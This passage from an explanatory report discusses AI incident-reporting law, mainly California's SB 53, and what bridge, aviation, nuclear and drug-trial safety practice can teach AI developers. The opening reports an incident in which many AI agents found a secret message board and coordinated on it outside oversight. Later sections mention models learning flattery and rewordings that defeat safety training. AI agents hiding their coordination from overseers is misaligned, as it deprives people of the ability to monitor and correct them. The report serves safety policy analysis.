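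Even the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. Mission Local reports that a state official told an August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the governor responded in September by asking state agencies how the law could cover such losses of control. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring for similar incidents during training and testing. The November panel recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline.

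### How many reports, and who sees them

No official count of reports filed under SB 53 seems to be public. The text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires California's emergency services office to produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. If the first summary contains no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether none occurred, the threshold excluded them, or companies did not comply. The legislator who chairs the state's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. New York's law also provides for annual public reports, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but those reports have not begun.

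The main argument for mandatory reporting is that it removes the penalty for honesty. If reporting is optional, a company that discloses 50 incidents looks worse than a rival that discloses five, even if the rival had more. Mandatory reporting can also produce a nearly complete record, as California's rule for self-driving cars does by covering every collision. But companies have a reason to interpret the legal definition of an incident narrowly, and if the reporting threshold is high, regulators learn about a problem only after people have died or nearly died.

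Voluntary reports can cover anything, including near misses, and can go into far more detail than mandatory ones. According to the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board and 700 joined in. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement". But with voluntary reports, the company decides what to leave out. OpenAI let outside researchers examine only 18 days, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it responded.

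A mandatory reporting scheme can still keep reports confidential. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests and requires the annual summary to be anonymous. This protects trade secrets, keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, and may make companies more candid. But other developers can't learn from the details, and the people harmed may never hear that an AI system was involved. Anonymity is also difficult with so few large developers, since any useful description of the Hugging Face attack would identify OpenAI. To preserve anonymity, an official may have to remove the details that would help others.

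Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs a confidential portal that accepts reports from developers and the public. The state may therefore learn of incidents that a company doesn't report, although people outside the company will rarely know whether an event meets the legal definition.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that SB 53 is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces for later policy, and that California must ensure reports of serious incidents contain enough information. To help anticipate side effects, a report would also need to include the system's version, how much it was used, the warning signs beforehand and the corrections the developer tried. Severe incidents could go into a public report once the flaw is fixed, while near misses stay confidential.

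A lower threshold would mean more work for the regulator, but perhaps a manageable amount. If 20 developers each filed five reports a week, the regulator would receive 5,200 a year. If each report took three hours to read and follow up, the work would require about nine full-time staff.

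## How far bridges, aircraft and other physical systems are a guide to software

Hazard analysis, staged trials and incident reporting began in industries that make physical things. People who recommend them for AI often argue by analogy that because engineers learned to make bridges and aircraft safe, developers can do the same with models. The analogy depends on several assumptions, some of which hold better than others. They are that physical systems, like AI systems, have side effects that appear only in use, that a passed test is evidence about similar cases, that parts fail at measurable rates, that backups fail independently, and that the surroundings stay much the same after the test.

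Two famous bridges support the claim about side effects in use. The other claims hold for AI only in part.

### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its deck was light, flexible and very narrow for its length, with solid steel girders eight feet deep along the sides. The deck had moved up and down in the wind since construction, which earned the bridge the nickname Galloping Gertie. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* recounts that nobody took this movement as a sign that the bridge was unsafe.

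On the morning of 7 November, the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten, a band holding one of the main cables slipped, and the deck began to twist instead, 12 times a minute, tilting the road up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later most of the central span fell into the water.

Textbooks long blamed the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge on resonance, in which regular pushes match a structure's natural rhythm, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) explain in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that later researchers rejected this because resonance would have peaked at a particular wind speed, but the bridge's twisting grew stronger as the wind rose.

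The main explanation now is torsional flutter, which WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* describes. Wind striking the solid girders formed swirls that twisted the deck slightly. The deck sprang back, and its own movement began to control the swirls, so each twist helped produce the next. A bridge normally loses energy as it moves, which engineers call damping. In flutter, the wind supplies energy faster than the bridge loses it, so the damping is effectively negative and the movement grows. Engineers still disagree about some details.

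The design met the standards of its time. A federal inquiry found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, but that the criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to moving ones. Wind had destroyed lighter suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but by the 1930s, according to WSDOT, the leading designers attributed those failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

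The replacement bridge has open trusses 33 feet deep and grates in the road that let the wind through. The United States now requires wind-tunnel tests on a model of every bridge built with federal money.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an account in Ingenia by two of the bridge's engineers at Arup, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When the bridge was crowded, it swayed sideways so much that people held on to the balustrades. The swaying died down whenever the crowd thinned or stopped walking. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

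The engineers concluded that people on the Millennium Bridge had fallen into step with a slight sway and made it worse. This is still the popular explanation, but Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that it reverses cause and effect. They reviewed reports of nearly 30 bridges that had swayed under crowds and found little evidence of people walking in step. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd had walked in time with the bridge. Film of the opening day shows heads and shoulders swaying together, but not feet landing together.

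In their own explanation, two people put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing the bridge to the left and the other to the right, and the pushes cancel. If the bridge then moves slightly, one person's leg becomes more slanted and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. On average, the difference pushes the bridge in the direction it is already moving. Neither person has to change pace for this to happen, though people may fall into step later, once the swaying is large.

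Each walker therefore cancels a little of the bridge's damping:

remaining damping = bridge's own damping − (number of walkers × damping each one cancels)

When the remaining damping falls below zero, the swaying grows. Physics World reports that a model by Belykh and others put the critical number at about 165 walkers, which matched Arup's tests. By the formula, 100 walkers would leave 39% of the damping, and the bridge would feel steady. Engineers who watched only for swaying would have passed the bridge after a trial with 100 people. If they had measured the damping as they added people, they could have predicted roughly how many people would bring it to zero.

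Arup did something similar after the bridge closed. Starting with 100 people, it measured how hard walkers pushed sideways and found that the force was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. AI developers can use the same approach when a failure appears only past a threshold. For example, a robotaxi company can track how busy its remote assistants are as the fleet grows, long before cars start queueing for help.

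Arup would have had to make the bridge at least nine times as stiff sideways, with a great deal of added visible structure, to move its natural frequency out of the dangerous range. It added damping instead, mainly with 37 devices that work like shock absorbers. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2002) puts the original damping at about 0.5% of critical damping, the level at which a structure returns to rest without swinging, and the target at about 20%. By the formula, this 40-fold increase allows 40 times as many walkers.

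Arup's repair worked because the firm had measured the force correctly, even though its explanation of the swaying was probably wrong. The explanation still matters for the next bridge. If walkers falling into step were the cause, a bridge that swayed much more slowly than people walk would be safe without expensive dampers. Belykh and colleagues warn that leaving the dampers out would be dangerous, because walkers can feed energy into bridges over a much wider range of frequencies. Similarly, a developer who fixes a side effect by trial and error may succeed without learning which other products are at risk.

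Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, found that the opening-day trouble could happen on any bridge that sways at less than about 1.3 cycles a second, given enough walkers, and was not due to the footbridge's unusual design. A crowd of demonstrators had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975, and somebody had filmed it. Few bridge engineers knew about such cases, because they had not been widely published.

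### What a test says about the next case

The classic argument that software differs from physical systems comes from *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). David Parnas, a computer scientist, had resigned from a US government panel on missile defence because he believed nobody could make a missile defence system's software trustworthy.

He argued that traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous systems, in which small changes in input cause small changes in output. Such systems contain "no hidden surprises" as long as their parts stay within their normal operating range. If a beam bends one centimetre under 10 tonnes and two centimetres under 20, an engineer can interpolate and expect about 1.5 centimetres under 15. Early digital machines were not continuous, but they had so few possible states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have many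 more states, but they consist largely of repeated small circuits, which engineers can test separately.

Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. The program may handle two nearby numbers correctly and still fail on a number between them.

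The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, shows how abrupt such a failure can be. It carried guidance software from Ariane 4, which converted a figure related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The figure had always fitted on Ariane 4's flights. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the conversion failed, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

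The Millennium Bridge shows that Parnas's contrast is too sharp. Continuous equations describe its motion, yet a few extra walkers can turn swaying that dies away into swaying that grows. Continuous systems still have an advantage, because measuring the right quantity may reveal a warning, such as falling damping.

Programmers can recover some of that advantage. They could have made Ariane's software record how close the figure came to its limit, and cap it instead of crashing. They can also limit what a program may do. For example, a marketplace can prevent its refund agent from paying out more than $100 without approval. Some programs can now be mathematically proved correct, which Parnas thought was far from practical even for small systems. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. But a proof needs a specification,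 and nobody knows how to write one for the requirement that a chatbot not leave its users lonelier.

Neural networks complicate the argument in another way, because they can be extremely steep. They are mostly continuous, since they multiply and add numbers, but a tiny change to the input can still change the output a lot. A small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each one by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction would typically move the total by about 0.04, but choosing each direction to raise the total would move it by 15. Both changes may be invisible to a person, and random testing would almost never find the harmful one. Researchers have produced such changes for real image classifiers since 2013.

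Text is harder still, because there is no word halfway between "may" and "must". The research on rare failures found that rewording a harmful request can make a harmful answer far more likely. Passing a test therefore gives some evidence about similar requests, but a developer can't assume that the model will treat two requests alike just because they look similar to a person.

Structural engineers also make structures stronger than the planned load requires. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, defines a safety factor as the greatest load a structure can bear divided by the load its designers planned for, and a safety margin as the difference between the two. A floor designed for four tonnes that can hold ten has a safety factor of 2.5 and a safety margin of six tonnes.

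His counterpart for machine learning is to divide a model's error rate by the lowest achievable rate under each of several conditions, and choose the model whose highest ratio is smallest. If a sepsis model makes errors on 6% of patients at one hospital, where the best possible model would make errors on 5%, the ratio is 1.2. If the figures at another hospital are 24% and 8%, the ratio there is 3, and the developer should work on that hospital first. This method is useful, but it protects only against conditions that somebody thought to include, whereas a floor's spare strength helps whatever the extra load is.

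### Faults that every copy shares

Khlaaf objects to both the analogy and FMEA because software does not fail at random, measurable rates the way hardware parts often do. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. Replacing a worn pump with an identical new one solves the problem, but reinstalling the same program does not, because the same input will make it fail again.

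The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when people assess software as if it were a mechanical part. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and found that the manufacturer had estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without counting programming faults. An earlier machine had one of the same faults, but separate safety circuits prevented the fault from hurting anyone.

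A software fault can be systematic while the inputs that trigger it arrive more or less at random. Counting failures, or applying the rule of three when there are none, therefore measures the software together with the way people are using it at the time. Khlaaf goes too far in concluding that measuring software's safety through random failures is not feasible.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 100 questions about combining drugs and one in 100,000 other questions. If questions about combining drugs make up 0.1% of the total, the overall rate is about two in 100,000. If a hospital adopts the chatbot and those questions rise to 10% of the total, the overall rate becomes about 101 in 100,000, even though the software hasn't changed. A bolt's failure rate also depends on its load, but engineers have charts for that, while a chatbot's developer has to measure the rate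 for each type of use separately.

Shared faults also undermine backups. If two pumps each fail on one occasion in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on one occasion in a million. A program that fails on one occasion in 1,000 will still fail that often if its backup is a second copy, because any input that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. Ariane 5's backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one, and it failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

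Nuclear engineers use a calculation for the cases in between. Suppose 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that affects both pumps, such as a flood. The chance that both fail is then

(0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000051

or about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the figure for independent pumps. Almost all of the risk now comes from the small shared part.

Using a different program as the backup helps less than one might hope. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write programs from the same specification, then ran each program a million times. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Language models trained on similar data may well share faults too. A developer who wants one model to check another can test this by running both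 on the same 10,000 cases. If each makes 100 mistakes and the mistakes are independent, the models should share about one. If they share 40, the checker is a much weaker safeguard than its error rate suggests.

### Systems that adapt

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that deep learning resembles a complex adaptive system, in which many parts respond to their surroundings and to one another. Such systems often react in unexpected ways to attempts to control them. For example, widening a road to reduce congestion may attract enough new drivers to fill it. Steinhardt thought the usual engineering remedies of reliable parts, separate modules and spare capacity would not be enough for AI, because its failures can come from the whole network rather than from any one part.

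In *Emergent Engineering*, Krakauer (2019) draws a similar contrast without focusing on AI. Classical engineers use well-understood principles and nearly faultless parts, keep the system where its behaviour is predictable, and prevent the parts from adapting. Economies and immune systems have unreliable parts that never stop adapting, and they often operate close to a tipping point. He thinks this difference helps explain why people reached the Moon but have struggled to cure cancer or stabilise economies.

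This argument applies better to some parts of AI than to others. A model adapts during training, and can learn to flatter users if they reward flattery. Once its developer releases it with fixed weights, the model stops adapting unless somebody retrains it. The people and institutions around it continue to adapt, as when job applicants all start using the same writing tool. Steinhardt accepted that the most troublesome features of complex systems, such as resistance to change, were not yet common in deep networks.

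The Millennium Bridge also shows that classical engineering can work even when people adapt. Walkers adjusted every step to the moving deck, but Arup still controlled the sway with ordinary dampers. This was possible because the crowd's average response followed a simple, easily measured rule. Engineers can also reuse that measurement, because people keep their balance in much the same way from year to year. People's responses to chatbots are less stable. A user who trusts a chatbot too much this year may be more sceptical next year, or may rely on it even more.

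Krakauer recommends working with adaptation by changing people's incentives and by accepting errors in individual parts as long as the errors average out. Changing incentives suits many of AI's social effects. If sellers bear the cost of every refund, the marketplace has little reason to restrain its refund agent, and charging the marketplace for its share could achieve more than rewriting the agent's instructions. Averaging needs more caution because the parts may all make the same errors. If five independent graders are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time, but five copies of one grader that always make the same mistakes will still be wrong 10% of the time.

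Kroll and colleagues reject the assumption that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety for it. They point to decades of safety engineering that deals with more than broken parts. STPA belongs to that tradition, so objections to methods that count broken parts do not apply to it.

This reply is strong where the trouble lies between components, as with a refund agent and the software that suspends sellers, but weaker for what happens inside a model. An analyst can diagram the refund system's controllers and the feedback each one receives, but no comparable diagram exists for a large network's billions of weights. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that treating such a model as one component packs a vast number of interactions into it. Their evidence comes from disasters, and many organisations that had no accident may have been just as rushed and overconfident. The cases therefore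 show how such habits contribute to accidents, but not how often they do.

### What software makes easier

Software is in some ways easier to test and repair than a bridge. Arup had only one Millennium Bridge to test, whereas a developer can test a thousand copies of a model until they fail and then discard them. Repairs kept the bridge closed for about 20 months, while OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o.

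Software developers can also keep much better records. Engineers studying the Tacoma Narrows collapse had a few films and one professor's stopwatch readings. Olson and colleagues found that later copies of the film run too fast, so generations of students have watched the bridge twist 18 times a minute instead of 12. An AI company can keep the exact request, the model version and every action an agent took, then run the same case again with one thing changed.

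These advantages are limited because replay still leaves out the user's reaction, and rapid change makes evidence go out of date. The record of a bridge that has stood for 50 years still applies to it, whereas a model may have a successor within months.

Being able to correct a system helps only if there is time to do it. Parnas thought that software becomes reliable only through changes made in the field, and described programmers travelling by helicopter to fix programs on Navy ships. Missile defence software could not be repaired this way, because the war might be over in about an hour. Time matters for AI too. If an AI tutor gives away answers, its developer can correct it before most pupils suffer much harm, but an agent that deletes files can do all its damage before anyone reads the log. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could send its cars new instructions quickly, but the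 cars that had already stopped still obstructed the road.

### Aviation, nuclear power and drug trials

Bridges are only one possible model for AI. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine also deal with harms that appear during use, and each has institutions that AI mostly lacks.

Aviation's reporting system grew out of a failure to share news of a near miss between airlines. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

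In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because they can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days.

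AI has no equivalent on that scale. California's confidential portal is a start, but the state law covers only rare and extreme incidents. An AI version would also miss more errors, because someone who gets a subtly wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out, whereas a pilot knows that she has flown too low. Reports from engineers, nurses and others who can recognise an error would probably be more useful than those from the general public.

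Aviation also shows the danger of relying on a safety record from a different setting. Boeing added a system to its 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system's success on a military tanker was enough evidence of safety. The airliner's version had important differences, and Boeing did not tell pilots about them. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A developer who puts a well-tested model into a new product should list what has changed, because the model's record comes from the old product.

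Nuclear plants use several layers of protection so that one failure should not release radiation. Engineers also have a short list of outcomes they must prevent, such as damage to the reactor core, and can work backwards from those to their possible causes. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and spreads lessons between them. Operators have a strong incentive to take part, since an accident at one plant can lead to restrictions on all of them. AI companies have a similar shared interest but no inspection system as thorough.

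The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows how layers of protection can fail together. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed disabled all but one of its 13 backup diesel generators. Similarly, a filter, a second model and a human reviewer may offer a chatbot little protection if all three miss the same kind of subtle flattery.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and international agreements, so it has little to offer a developer who is looking for side effects. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose while AI has countless uses, and that AI is much harder to detect. Hatz replies that an imperfect comparison can still be useful, because people learn something by working out why a nuclear policy would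 not work for AI. That is reasonable as long as people examine the differences, but it does not justify copying a rule because it worked for reactors.

Drug trials are the best model for slow effects because they measure what happens to patients, while most AI tests measure only what the model produces. Before approving a drug, regulators usually want randomized trials with outcomes the company named in advance. A typical final-stage trial in the United States has between 300 and 3,000 participants. Even if none of 3,000 participants has a particular reaction, the rule of three shows that its true rate could still be one in 1,000, so monitoring has to continue after approval.

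The painkiller Vioxx shows why the comparison group matters. Merck began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months than among people taking a placebo. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor could not tell from a single case whether the drug had caused it. It is similarly hard to tell whether a chatbot has caused a user's loneliness.

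AI companies do not generally have to run such trials before a release. One objection to them is that a company might replace a model before an 18-month trial had finished, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same for decades. Developers could partly avoid this problem by testing features that last across versions, such as a warm tone or a memory of past conversations. Spillovers between people are also more common with AI than with painkillers, so AI trials need to randomise whole groups more often.

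### Comparing the properties

How well a method carries over to software depends on the properties it relies on, of which repeatability is the least obvious. Ordinary software normally gives the same result for the same input, although Parnas noted that this does not hold when several processes run at once and the order of events varies. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so one safe answer is weak evidence about the next. Retraining can also change answers unrelated to the reason for retraining.

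| Property | Structures | Ordinary software | Trained models | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margins | Extra strength protects against many kinds of load | Spare capacity helps with heavy traffic, but not with a faulty instruction | Developers can measure margins only for conditions they test | Record how close each test came to failing, as well as whether it passed |
| Repeatability | Materials vary a little, within known limits | Usually high, except when timing matters | Answers vary between runs, and retraining can change any of them | Run important tests many times, and again after every change |
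| Independence of failures | Often good, except in a flood, storm or earthquake | Every copy has the same faults | Copies share faults, and different models may share some too | Count the failures that a system and its backup have in common |
| Stable surroundings | Wind and walking change slowly, though crowds can grow | Connected programs change often | Users change their habits in response to the model | Repeat measurements after release, and whenever the users or uses change |
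| Reversibility | Repairs can take months or years | Rollback can take minutes, but past actions remain | Rollback is fast unless the weights are public, but habits and lost skills remain | Require stronger evidence before allowing actions that nobody can undo |
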